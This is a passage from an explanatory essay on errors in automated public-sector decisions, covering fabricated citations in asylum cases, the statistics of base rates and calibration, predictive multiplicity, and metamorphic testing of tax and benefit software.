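Developers then measure models on tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever a model has any chance of being right. With a 10% chance, for example, it scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead lost three points, a guess with probability p of being right would earn p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the main existing tests in this direction. They think adding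 more tests for hallucination would do little while the tests that dominate the rankings still reward guessing.

Another suggested cause is the use of human ratings. After the initial training, developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), those people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A plausible invention can then get a higher rating than an honest admission of uncertainty, whatever the tests reward. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents these accounts along with a more pessimistic one, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs. If the proof is right, an agency can manage and disclose the problem but never eliminate it. The proof does not show how often a model errs on a particular kind of input,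 such as asylum interviews.

*The System Hallucination Scale* cites more hopeful work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models can judge fairly well how likely their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are to be right. If that also holds for letters and summaries, which are much less tidy, some fabrication happens even though the model has usable information about its own uncertainty.

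Guessing explains an invented policy note better than it explains the omission of "on a good day" from Mrs Dunn's interview summary. Those words were in the model's input, so there was no gap to fill with a guess, and a model that never guessed could still leave them out.

### The Moroccan woman's policy note

A Moroccan woman sought asylum in Britain with her child. She said she had fled a forced marriage, rape and severe violence, and that her husband, a convicted criminal, would kill her if she returned. The Home Office refused her claim in a letter that relied on a Country Policy and Information Note on Morocco dated July 2021, which supposedly showed that women in her position could return safely.

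The Home Office's *CPIN Purpose methodology and use* explains that the department's Country Policy and Information Team drafts these notes mainly for the officials who decide asylum claims or defend the decisions. Immigration judges also use the notes, which the team publishes on the government website, so anyone can look one up. The first judge to hear the woman's appeal nevertheless accepted the reference and dismissed the appeal, according to *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026), an article on the Moroccan news site Bladi.

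In a decision of 14 July 2026, the judge in the next court, the Upper Tribunal, found no trace of the note in public records, and the Home Office's country policy team could not confirm that it existed. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use*, which like the Bladi article relies on the Guardian's reporting, quotes his conclusion that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed". He compared using the note to relying on "bogus evidence" and treated it as a serious procedural irregularity.

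He was less certain where the reference came from. He thought the references to the note "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence", and that if AI had invented the note, this was "an extremely serious failing". But he made clear that nobody had yet shown that it had.

The Home Office later produced an internal note on Morocco that it had never published or given to the tribunal. This suggests a more innocent explanation, that an official had read the note and cited it under the wrong title. That mistake would explain why nobody could find the document, but not why the letter described Morocco as generally safe for women facing domestic violence or forced marriage. The note doesn't reach that conclusion, and it records widespread child marriage and the absence of an explicit law against marital rape.

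An official could have made both mistakes without software. In 2019, before the department had generative tools, its refusal letter to a Jamaican man described him as fearing he would be "unlawfully killed on return to Iraq". The man complained that the letter contained "cut-and-paste information about Iraq", according to Middle East Monitor's *UK accused of ‘copy and paste’ asylum decisions* (2019).

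Other evidence makes it reasonable to suspect AI. One of the Home Office's two asylum tools is a chat program for searching country policy documents, and Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* points out that it generates new text instead of only retrieving existing text. The department finished introducing the tool in July 2025, and Open Rights Group says there is no quality check on its output. Officials may also have used other programs. *Großbritannien*, an article in the partisan Austrian outlet ZurZeit, quotes Britain's border inspector, John Tuckett, as saying his staff found signs of improper use of Copilot and ChatGPT in asylum decision letters. None of this shows which program, if any, the official in the Moroccan case used. The Home Office doesn't tell claimants when it uses AI on their cases, so the judge had to infer its use from the style of a letter.

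The Home Office did not answer the judge's remarks about AI. Its spokesperson told the press that officials assess every claim individually on the latest available evidence, and that the government is increasing removals of people with no right to stay. The department has also responded more generally to criticism from Open Rights Group, saying that trained specialists make asylum decisions while AI helps them process interview records and country information, according to UA.News' *ORG says UK Home Office secretly uses AI*. The woman's appeal was still open when the press reported the ruling at the end of July.

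### The phantom quotation

A Canadian tribunal member quoted a court ruling that nobody can find, though the evidence suggests that AI was not the source. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) describes the case, *Horvath v. Canada*. Canada gave refugee protection to a former police employee from Hungary in 2016, then learned that he had been convicted there of harassing his ex-partner. He said he had known nothing of the charge and that his old police force had invented it in revenge. In 2024 the Refugee Protection Division, part of Canada's immigration tribunal, took away his refugee status.

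The Refugee Convention excludes people who committed a serious non-political crime before they arrived, so the case depended partly on whether harassment is serious enough. The member quoted the Federal Court, without naming the case: "Canadian Courts have consistently held that criminal harassment is a serious non-political crime." On 3 November 2026 Judge Angus Grant of the Federal Court ruled that the quotation appears nowhere in the court's decisions. He found other errors as well and sent the case back.

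The member had quoted a "phantom" decision that appeared to settle the question the tribunal had to answer. Grant treated this as more serious than forgetting to give the reference for a real ruling, which would have been inconsequential, or accurately paraphrasing established law without a reference, which would not have worried him greatly.

He called it "completely unclear" how the quotation had come about. Nobody raised AI in the proceedings. The man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, might have gained from blaming AI, but he told Mach that he doesn't think the member used it. He suspects carelessness and thinks the member misunderstood the large volume of case law the government had supplied. The tribunal says it directs its members not to use AI when they write decisions. The member may have disobeyed, but there is no positive evidence of AI use.

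A lawyer who finds a quotation with no source has shown that the reason is unsupported, but not what produced the quotation. Grant did not need to know the cause, but it matters to the agency, because a careless member affects the cases he writes, while a tool that invents policy notes could do so in any case where an official uses it.

### A refusal with evidence behind it and an invented reason

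Suppose Mrs Dunn's file also contains a report from a physiotherapist, who watched her walk on four ordinary days. She managed about 250 metres each time. The official never mentions this report. The refusal letter's only reason is that paragraph 14 of the policy excludes anyone who can walk to a shop, but the policy ends at paragraph 12. The physiotherapist's evidence would support a refusal, but the stated reason is fabricated. Is the refusal an error?

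There is a case for answering no. The benefit is for people who can't walk 200 metres on most days, and the best evidence suggests she can. If the agency withdraws the letter, writes a better one and refuses her again, she will have waited longer for the same result. An English case gives this view some support. A senior prosecutor defending a decision to prosecute a boy cited a precedent that does not exist, probably because of an AI-generated summary in an internet search. UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited non-existent precedent in High Court* reports that the High Court found the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory, but that the citation had not affected the outcome.

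One way to distinguish that case from *Horvath* is to strike out the false statement and see what remains. In the English case, enough remained for the court to reach the same result. In *Horvath*, striking out the quotation removes the member's apparent authority on the main question. Mrs Dunn's letter contains no other reason. The physiotherapist's report is in her file, but the official may never have read it.

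It is also uncertain whether the report would have led to a refusal. Mrs Dunn might have explained that all four visits came just after a steroid injection, when she walks much better than usual. She had no reason to mention this, because the letter was about paragraph 14 and she would have spent her appeal arguing about that. The second worker in the Robodebt case had a similar complaint. He owed exactly the $4,000 stated in his notice, but all the agency's evidence of the debt applied equally to the woman who owed nothing.

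The refusal is therefore an error because the letter contains fabricated content, whatever the truth about her walking, and the agency has given her no valid reason for refusing. The outcome may still be correct, since she may not qualify for the benefit. The agency could begin to find out by showing her the physiotherapist's report and asking for her response.

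## Average performance and correctness in one case

If Mrs Dunn's adviser complains about the refusal, the agency might reply that its software handles a claim in minutes and gave the right answer in 95% of test cases. Both statements may be true, but the adviser is asking whether the software was right about Mrs Dunn.

Speed is the easiest of the three to measure and the least informative about the other two. Nevada's estimate of five minutes per draft ruling would be the same if every draft cited the wrong law. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, warn against the related mistake of taking efficient allocation to mean "doing more with less". They look at tools that rank people for scarce help such as housing. If a city has 100 homes and 300 people in its top category, each of the 300 has one chance in three and everybody in a lower category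 has none, however quickly the city ranks them.

### From usually right to right here

To get from its test result to Mrs Dunn, the agency has to argue roughly as follows:

1. In a test, the software's output matched the recorded answer in 95% of cases.
2. The recorded answers were correct.
3. The claims the agency now decides are like the claims in the test.
4. Nothing known about Mrs Dunn's claim, including the output itself, makes an error more or less likely than in the average claim.
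5. So there is a 95% chance that the output in her claim is right.
6. So it is right.

Anyone who has the test results can check step 1 by counting. Step 2 is less reliable because the recorded answer is often a stand-in for the truth, such as an official's refusal counted as proof of fraud. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes this problem in tools that predict reoffending, some of which, including the American tool COMPAS, count a new arrest as a new crime. Even a return to prison can be a misleading sign of reoffending, because courts are slow and a person may go back for something he did before his first sentence.

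RisCanvi, the tool Singh and Castillo studied, shows how step 3 can fail. Prison staff in Catalonia have used it since 2009 to help assess the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Its predictions were 60.8% accurate for people released between 2010 and 2014, 44% of whom reoffended, and 71.5% accurate for people released in 2019, 29% of whom reoffended. The tool had not improved, since it missed about 84% of reoffenders in both periods and wrongly predicted reoffending slightly more often in the second. Its accuracy rose because it predicts that most people won't reoffend, and a larger share of the 2019 group didn't.

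Step 4 is almost never true, since an agency nearly always knows something about a claim that changes the odds. On the last step, a decision with a 95% chance of being right still has a 5% chance of being wrong. Even if 95% were enough to justify a refusal, the refusal could still be wrong.

### Looking for something rare

The probability that a result is correct can differ greatly depending on what the result is. Suppose an agency runs a fraud detector on 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. The detector correctly classifies 95% of the fraudulent claims and 95% of the honest ones, so its accuracy is 95%.

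There are 1,000 fraudulent claims, and the detector flags 950 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 honest claims, or 4,950, which brings the total to 5,900 flags. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is therefore 950 ÷ 5,900, or about 16%. If the agency knows nothing about a claimant except that the detector flagged her, she is probably honest.

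The same detector is right about 99.95% of the 94,100 claims it passes. When an official quotes 95% to a flagged claimant, that figure averages the small group of flagged claims with the very large group of passed claims, where errors are rare.

The result depends on the base rate. The next table keeps the detector the same and changes only how common fraud is.

| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged claims that are fraudulent |
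|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |

For this detector, accuracy and positive predictive value coincide only when half the claims are fraudulent. At a base rate of 1%, it would have to classify just over 99% of honest claims correctly for even half its flags to be right. It may still be useful, because an investigator who checks flagged claims will find fraud about sixteen times as often as one who picks claims at random. A flag is therefore a good reason to check a claim before others, but a very bad reason to refuse it.

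### Unusual files

Facts in the file can change the odds too. Suppose a tool that works out entitlements is right for 98% of people overall, but for only 70% of the 5% whose files are unusual, perhaps because their condition varies from day to day or they have several part-time jobs. It must then be right for about 99.5% of the others:

(98 − 0.05 × 70) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 99.5

In 10,000 cases, 500 people have unusual files. The tool gets 150 of these cases wrong, but only about 50 of the other 9,500, so three-quarters of the errors affect 5% of the people. If one of those 500 people asks how likely her result is to be wrong, the agency could give her a better answer than the overall error rate of 2%, because the rate for unusual files is 30%.

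The agency could only have told her that if someone had counted errors separately for unusual files. A test of 200 cases would contain about ten such files, and the tool would get about three of them wrong. A manager who looked at the total would see an accuracy of around 98% and not investigate further.

### One person, many groups

The agency would have to decide which similarities count before it could use the error rate for people like Mrs Dunn. Suppose its model makes a serious mistake in 2% of its summaries for people in their fifties, 4% of those from telephone interviews and 15% of those about conditions that vary from day to day. She belongs to all three groups, and all three figures are accurate.

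Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, illustrates it with a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. One could estimate his risk of failing from how often he fails other exams, or from how often other students fail statistics. Suppose the first figure is 10% and the second 40%. Each estimate is reasonable, but neither takes account of both Karl's ability and the exam's difficulty. The two kinds of record can be combined mathematically, but Dawid describes the method as highly non-trivial to use.

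Narrowing the group helps at first. The agency could look only at people in their fifties with variable conditions whom it interviewed by telephone. But if its test contained only twelve of them and one mistake, the 8% error rate would be little more than a guess. Each further detail shrinks the group, until only Mrs Dunn is left and there is no rate to calculate. Dawid considers whether the rate might settle, as details are added, at some "deep" risk that is really hers. He finds little evidence that it would, and such evidence would be hard to collect because the matching people run out.

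### What calibration promises

A risk score seems to avoid the problem by giving each person a number of her own. Developers often defend such scores by showing that they are calibrated. If Y is 1 when a claim contains a serious misstatement and 0 when it doesn't, and s(X) is the score the model gives to a claim with recorded characteristics X, calibration means:

P(Y = 1 | s(X) = v) = v, for every score v

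Calibration means that 70% of all the claims that score 0.70 contain a misstatement. *Safe Probability* (2016) similarly defines calibration for any kind of prediction as requiring that, whenever someone predicts a particular distribution of outcomes, the outcomes follow that distribution.

Calibration describes everyone with the same score, so two calibrated tools can give one person different scores. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims contain a misstatement. Tool A gives every claim a score of 0.20, which is calibrated but doesn't distinguish between claims. Tool B also uses work history. It gives 500 claims a score of 0.35, and 175 of them contain a misstatement. It gives the other 500 a score of 0.05, and 25 of them do, so Tool B is calibrated too. If Mrs Dunn's claim is among the second 500, neither tool is mistaken even though Tool A puts her risk at 20% and Tool B puts it at 5%.

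*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects to the common claim that calibration within each group makes a score mean the same thing for every individual. It argues that nobody has justified inferring an individual's probability from a group's frequency. Unless predictions are perfect, each person belongs to some groups in which the scores are calibrated and others in which they aren't.

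Dawid tries to defend the idea of individual risk by making calibration stricter. Suppose it rains every other day and a forecaster always announces a 50% chance. He passes the ordinary test, since it rains on half the days when he says 50%. He fails if someone checks only the odd-numbered days, on which it always rains. The strictest test checks every subset of days that one could pick out using the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Dawid shows that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test, their forecasts must converge over time.

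This result is remarkable because it nearly determines individual probabilities from frequencies alone, but it holds only in the limit. One can change any finite number of forecasts and still pass, so an agency could replace Mrs Dunn's 0.70 with 0.10 and the test would never detect the change. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass. The probabilities also depend on the forecaster's information. A forecaster who also measures wind speed will settle on different probabilities, which are just as valid. Dawid himself thinks there are no objective individual risks.

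### Calibration for many groups at once

A more practical improvement is multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced. It requires scores to be calibrated within each of a long list of groups, which may overlap, as well as overall. Leaving aside allowances for rare scores, the condition for every group G on the list and every score v is:

|P(Y = 1 | s(X) = v, X in G) − v| ≤ α

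Here α is a small permitted error. Suppose 1,000 claims score 0.70. Of the 500 from people with steady conditions, 450 contain a misstatement, as do 250 of the 500 from people with variable conditions. The score is perfectly calibrated overall, but too low for the first group and too high for the second. If both groups were on the list, the tool would have to move their scores to about 0.90 and 0.50. This would benefit Mrs Dunn, whose condition varies, although 0.50 is still an average over 500 people.

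Someone also has to list the right groups. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) uses a version that allows partial membership, so a claimant whose condition varies a little could count as 0.3 of a member, for example. Small groups are also a problem because, as *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) explains, the usual measure weights each error by the size of the group. If the scores for 1% of claimants are wrong by 30 percentage points, that adds only 0.3 points to the measure. The paper therefore also reports the error of the worst group after correcting for size.

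### Ranges that cover most people

Some tools give a range instead of a single figure, for example that a person will need between 6 and 14 hours of help a week. In one simple method, split conformal prediction, the agency sets aside 99 past cases that it did not use to build the model, compares the model's prediction with the true figure in each, and ranks the errors by size. It then uses the 95th smallest error as the margin on either side of every new prediction. If that error is 4 hours and the model predicts 10, the range is 6 to 14. If the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, at least 95% of such ranges will contain the true figure. This holds even for a bad model, although its ranges will be wide.

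Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, distinguish two promises that such a range could make. With Y for the true figure and C(X) for the range, they are:

| Promise | Formal statement | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal coverage | P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 0.95 | The range is right for at least 95% of people |
| Conditional coverage | P(Y in C(X) given X = x) ≥ 0.95, for almost every x | The range is right at least 95% of the time for people with any given set of characteristics |

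Split conformal prediction provides only marginal coverage. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose ranges for patients could be right 95% of the time overall but never right for anyone under 25, if they were right often enough for everyone else.

We would like conditional coverage, but earlier researchers proved that no useful method can guarantee it without assumptions about how characteristics relate to outcomes. If the characteristics vary continuously, any method with that guarantee must give ranges of infinite average length. This is because the data contain nobody exactly like the next person, and without assumptions the figure for her exact combination of characteristics could be anything. If the form has only a few tick-boxes, many people share the same characteristics and the proof doesn't apply, but the guarantee is then about everyone who ticked the same boxes.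 *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) confirms that these limits still stand and lists similar ones for estimates of averages and medians.

Barber and colleagues asked whether ranges could meet a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude way to do this is to make the ranges so wide that they are wrong for only 0.5% of people overall. Even if all those people belonged to one group containing a tenth of the population, the ranges would be wrong for only 5% of that group. Barber and colleagues' main theorem shows that no method does substantially better.

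A developer can still name a limited set of groups in advance, such as men under 25, and guarantee coverage in each. With enough data, the developer can also assume that people with similar characteristics have similar outcomes. This assumption is sensible for many purposes, but an agency and a claimant with an unusual illness may disagree about whether it holds in her case.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

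An agency that judges models only by accuracy may still be unable to choose between them. Two models that are each wrong about 30 people in 100 could be wrong about the same 30 and never disagree, or wrong about entirely different people and disagree about 60. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models of about the same accuracy give different predictions for the same person. An applicant who is refused a loan has reason to ask why the lender didn't use an equally good model that would have approved it. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this problem.

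A common measure is self-consistency, the probability that two models picked at random from a set agree about a given person. If 90 of 100 models predict that the person will default and 10 predict that they won't, self-consistency is about 82%. If the models split 50 to 50, it is about 49%, and the person's result depends on which model is in use. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists other measures, including the range of probabilities that the models give one person. For Mrs Dunn, an agency could report that equally good models give probabilities from 0.35 to 0.75, which would be more candid than reporting only 0.70.

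How often this happens varies a great deal. The best evidence from a tool in public use comes from Singh and Castillo, who built 78 scoring models for the Catalan prisons, all with similar accuracy and similarly small differences in error rates between groups. For people released in 2019, two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed for nearly 70% of people. The disagreements were mostly about people close to the threshold. This is much more agreement than the models' accuracy alone guarantees, even though the models weighted the facts about a person quite differently.

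This level of agreement is also higher than earlier work suggested. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on random resamplings of the COMPAS data and found that for nearly a quarter of people the prediction was essentially a coin toss. The difference may be partly due to Singh and Castillo's rules, such as the rule that a sign of rehabilitation can never raise someone's risk, because they leave fewer models to choose from. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) examines more generally when models trained on separate samples will roughly agree on most inputs, so it would be wrong to treat heavy disagreement as inevitable.

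In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 medical imaging models in batches of 50. The models in each batch differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In the main experiments, all but two were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their batch. Yet the share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one batch trained on blood cells to 50% for one trained on breast ultrasounds. A breast ultrasound patient might therefore get a different diagnosis because of a random number. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates the same danger with two versions of a language model that are both 60% accurate but overlap in only 20% of their predictions.

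Changing a language model's prompt, without retraining the model, can change many individual answers while leaving average accuracy almost the same. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave models the same multiple-choice questions in different formats. On a medical test, GPT-NeoX-20B got about 29% right in every format, varying by less than half a percentage point, but its answers to 52% of the questions depended on the format. These were old, weak models on hard questions, so the figure is no guide to the summaries that agencies produce today. Still, the result shows that a developer who finds the same accuracy with five different prompts cannot conclude that the choice of prompt makes no difference to individuals.

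Agreement among predictions doesn't show that they are correct. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that every model got wrong. Ganesh and colleagues describe a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. One model recommended tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, regardless of how they ordered the options. An agency can use disagreement to identify fragile predictions, but it may miss mistakes that all the models share.

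### What a good average is worth

A defender of the agency can accept all this and still have a strong case. Average accuracy is real evidence, and usually much better evidence than an official's confidence in his own judgement. Dawid notes that professionals in medicine, law and psychiatry often trust their judgement of individual cases when it is far from valid. Officials also have bad days, and two may disagree about the same file. If officials get 8% of 100,000 claims wrong and software gets 5% wrong, 3,000 fewer people get a wrong decision when the agency uses the software. Rejecting it because nobody can prove it right in each case would wrong those 3,000 people to uphold a standard that officials don't meet either.

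There is also some evidence that better average performance reduces arbitrariness. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger model for the breast ultrasounds, average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all the models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points.

This is a good argument for choosing the software, provided the comparison counts the errors that matter. Singh and Castillo compared RisCanvi with a policy of assigning each inmate the lowest risk calculated by any of their own models. Applied to 1,000 people released in 2019, the two methods' error rates work out roughly as follows.

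| | RisCanvi | Lowest-risk policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders the tool missed | 244 | 90 |
| Other people it wrongly predicted would reoffend | 37 | 197 |
| Total errors | 281 | 287 |

RisCanvi and the lowest-risk policy are almost equally accurate. The lowest-risk policy, despite its name, protects the public better, but it wrongly labels about five times as many people as future criminals. Singh and Castillo prefer their policy, partly because it does far better on average when reoffenders and others count equally. Whether that better average means fewer wronged people depends on who counts as wronged.

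A method that is more accurate on average can also wrong different people. In the example above, some of the 5,000 people whose cases the software gets wrong would have had a correct decision from an official. Similarly, when Lockfisch and colleagues switched to a larger model for X-rays, accuracy barely changed, but about 5% of the images moved between full agreement and disagreement. Telling the people who lose from such a switch that more people gained does not compensate them.

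A claimant can also use the defender's argument to judge what to expect before anyone has looked at her file. Dawid explains that it is reasonable to apply a group's rate to one member when nothing we know distinguishes that member from the rest. A teacher who knows only that 20% of a class will fail should put Karl's risk at 20%, but should stop doing so on learning that Karl is unusually bright. The agency's 95% was likewise a fair estimate for Mrs Dunn's summary until her adviser found the words "on a good day" on page seven of the transcript.

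## Finding faults in calculations and scores when the right answer is unknown

Software testers normally run a program on inputs for which they already know the right output. They call their source of right answers an oracle, which might be a set of worked examples or an expert with a calculator. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that many programs have no oracle, or only one that is impractical to use. People often write a program because they can't get the answer any other way. Testers now call the lack of a usable oracle the oracle problem.

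Tax and benefit software usually has an oracle, meaning a way to establish the right answer, but using it costs too much. In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) count over 2,600 pages of federal tax statute in the United States, and nearly 9,000 including official regulations and rulings. A specialist could work out one family's tax from them, but nobody will pay her to do it for 30,000 families. A risk score has no oracle at all, because no law specifies whether a particular person should have scored 0.70 or 0.40.

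### Comparing outputs with each other

Metamorphic testing can find faults in a program when the right output is unknown, by comparing the program's outputs with each other. The tester relies on knowing how a change to the input should affect the output. For example, nobody can list every web page that a search engine ought to find, but adding a word to a search should not produce more results.

The invented benefit in the Robodebt example pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Suppose a claimant earned $300 in one fortnight. The test goes like this:

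1. The tester looks for a change that makes no difference in law. The benefit depends on total earnings in the fortnight, so it shouldn't matter whether the $300 came on one payslip or two.
2. She enters one payslip for $300, and the program awards $400.
3. She enters two payslips for $150 each, dated in the same fortnight, and leaves everything else alone.
4. She compares the two awards. If the second is also $400, the program passes. If it is $450, at least one of the awards is wrong.

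An award of $450 would mean that the program had applied the $100 allowance to each payslip separately. The tester can find this fault without knowing that $400 is the right answer, which helps in a real scheme, where dozens of interacting rules can make the right answer hard to work out. The comparison alone doesn't show which award is wrong. But if one of the two claims is a real person's, a failed test shows that either her award is wrong or the program would pay a different amount to someone with the same entitlement.

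A pass shows less. If the program took off 60 cents for every dollar instead of 50, it would award $380 both times.

The first step is a claim about the law, which the tester may get wrong. Britain's Universal Credit counts earnings by the month, so someone paid every four weeks is paid twice in one of those months each year. Columbia Journalism Review's *When automation in government services fails* describes this mismatch between how the system calculates income and how people earn it. A tester who assumed that pay dates never matter would report a software fault, even though the software may be applying the regulations as written.

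### Sixteen tests of tax software

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues applied this method to OpenTaxSolver, a free program for preparing American tax returns. With tax experts' help, they wrote 16 relations that its results should satisfy. Several concern the earned income tax credit, which supports low-paid workers. In 2020, for example, married people who filed separate returns could not get the credit, so claiming it should have gained them nothing. For each relation, their tool spent 15 minutes inventing taxpayers and comparing them. The table gives the failures for four relations, averaged over ten runs.

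| What should hold | 2018 and 2019 versions | 2020 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A taxpayer who is blind or at least 65 does no worse than an otherwise identical one who is neither | 0 | 0 of 36,255 | 0 of 32,456 |
| Married people filing separately gain nothing by claiming the earned income credit (a gain allowed from 2021) | 0 | 16,381 of 19,936 | 0 of 32,343 |
| Couples above the income limit gain nothing by claiming it | 0 | 18,258 of 18,258 | 16,556 of 16,556 |
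| Medical expenses below 7.5% of income bring no gain | 0 | 15 of 36,160 | 5,508 of 27,348 |

Seven of the 16 relations failed in the 2020 version and six in the 2021 version. Some of these failures were trivial, caused by rounding when the result was close to zero. The serious ones mostly came from missing eligibility checks. One of them disappeared in 2021 because the law changed to let separate filers claim the credit, which made the program's unchanged behaviour correct.

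The missing check matters even if, as a developer could object, the taxpayer typed in the credit herself and the program only did the sum. She may have to pay a penalty for the error, because the US Tax Court held in 2013 that misusing tax software, even by accident, is no defence.

The method can also focus on a single taxpayer by repeatedly varying her details. If one variation in twenty broke a relation, 90 passes in a row would happen only about 1% of the time. After 90 passes, the tester can be fairly confident that at least 95% of such variations satisfy the relation, but this is far from showing that her tax is right.

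Comparing taxpayers in pairs misses some large errors. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, give the example of a single person with $20,000 of taxable income. She owes 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on the rest, or $2,168. A faulty program that applied 12% to the full amount would calculate $2,400, but it would still pass a test that checks whether people with higher incomes pay more tax.

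One proposed test compares more than two taxpayers to check that a program applies different tax rates at different income levels. Suppose the rate rises from 12% to 22% at $40,525, and the tester enters incomes of $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000. Tax should rise by 12 cents per extra dollar between the first and second incomes, and by an average of almost 18 cents between the first and third. A program that applies a flat rate fails because it gives the same figure for both.

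Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues also used language models to write and test a tax program. One copy of a model turned the tax rules into specifications, others wrote the program, and another created comparison tests and sent failures back for repair. The next table shows the share of test cases the program got right in the worst of ten attempts at the hardest of six tasks, the taxation of retirement withdrawals.

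| Model | No comparison tests | Pairs of taxpayers | Three or more taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 86% | 93% |

These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably start with higher scores. The tests helped all three models but made them process about four times as much text. The researchers still needed an oracle to calculate these percentages, so they wrote a reference program by hand and checked it at the points where rates and limits change. They acknowledge that it may still contain errors.

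### Recalculating from the law

A metamorphic test can show that something is wrong, but not what the award should have been. To find that out, someone who has not seen the agency's code has to apply the law to the same entries and compare the result with the award. They can do this by hand for one claim. For thousands, they can write the legal rules as a second program and run both programs on the same claims.

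Sometimes a government has already written its rules as code. The French tax authority writes its rules in its own programming language, and Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues describe work by Merigoux and others that translates them into ordinary languages such as Python. Someone who runs the translated rules can check whether a tax bill follows the authority's reading of the law, but still needs the statute to check the reading itself.

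Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, used recalculation to test a public website, Pennsylvania's "Do I Qualify?" tool. People enter details of their household and find out whether they are likely to get benefits such as food aid or subsidised child care. The tool doesn't make the formal decision, but a family that gets a discouraging answer may never apply, and it has no official refusal to appeal against. The state refused to release the code, so in September 2019 the researchers tested the website from outside:

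1. They built 68,983 realistic households, mostly from census survey records, and estimated the details that the survey lacked, such as savings.
2. A script typed each household into the website and saved the answers.
3. A researcher with degrees in law and computer science searched hundreds of pages of statutes and manuals for the eligibility rules and wrote them as code.
4. They compared the two sets of answers and looked for patterns in the disagreements.

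The website found none of the households eligible for subsidised child care. The researchers counted 3,198 eligible households on their strictest reading of the rules, and 4,641 on a more generous reading that allowed for parents who might be about to start work. They didn't have to settle which reading was right, because the website was wrong on both. To check that their script was not at fault, they also entered ten of the eligible households by hand, and the website refused all ten.

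For food aid, the website rejected at least 497 households that qualified. One was a family of four with an income limit of $41,200. The parents earned $39,000 and their sixteen-year-old son earned $5,000. The family qualified because the rules exclude the earnings of a schoolchild under 18 who lives with a parent. When a researcher entered the family again with the son's earnings at zero, the website found them eligible. This was a metamorphic test on a single household, since changing earnings that the law disregards should not change the result.

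In Spain, outsiders found faults in a formal decision system from its documents. The government uses a program called BOSCO to determine who gets a discount on electricity bills. Civio, an organisation that campaigns for open government, obtained a description of the program's functions and a set of test cases. According to Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), these were enough to show that the design excluded people who were entitled to the discount. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to release the source code as well. Comparing the code with the description could reveal where the program departs from it.

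### When both calculations share a mistake

Two programs that agree may both be wrong if they rely on the same outdated source. Pennsylvania's manual on cash assistance still described monthly payments of around $200 for very poor disabled people, although a new law had ended them on 1 August 2019. Escher and Banovic noticed the error and left the payments out of their own program. If they and the state's programmers had both relied on the manual, both programs would have found people eligible for a benefit that no longer existed.

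Two calculations are especially likely to agree on a wrong answer when an agency commissions the check itself and supplies its own guidance as the specification. If the Australian government had told a second programmer to average people's incomes, that programmer would have calculated the same false Robodebt debts. The person doing the recalculation should therefore work from the statute and the court rulings on it, and ideally should not have helped write the guidance. The same risk arises when a language model writes both the program and the tests, because it may build a misreading of a rule into both.

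### Checking one risk score

Mrs Dunn cannot check her score of 0.70 by recalculating it, and she may not be able to find out how the agency produced it. In *Code and Consequences*, Gilman (2026) describes welfare fraud detection systems as opaque and largely unaccountable, and reports that agencies using them have wrongly accused thousands of people. Some checks are still possible without the model's code if the agency discloses the entries and is willing to run the model again. The figures that follow are invented.

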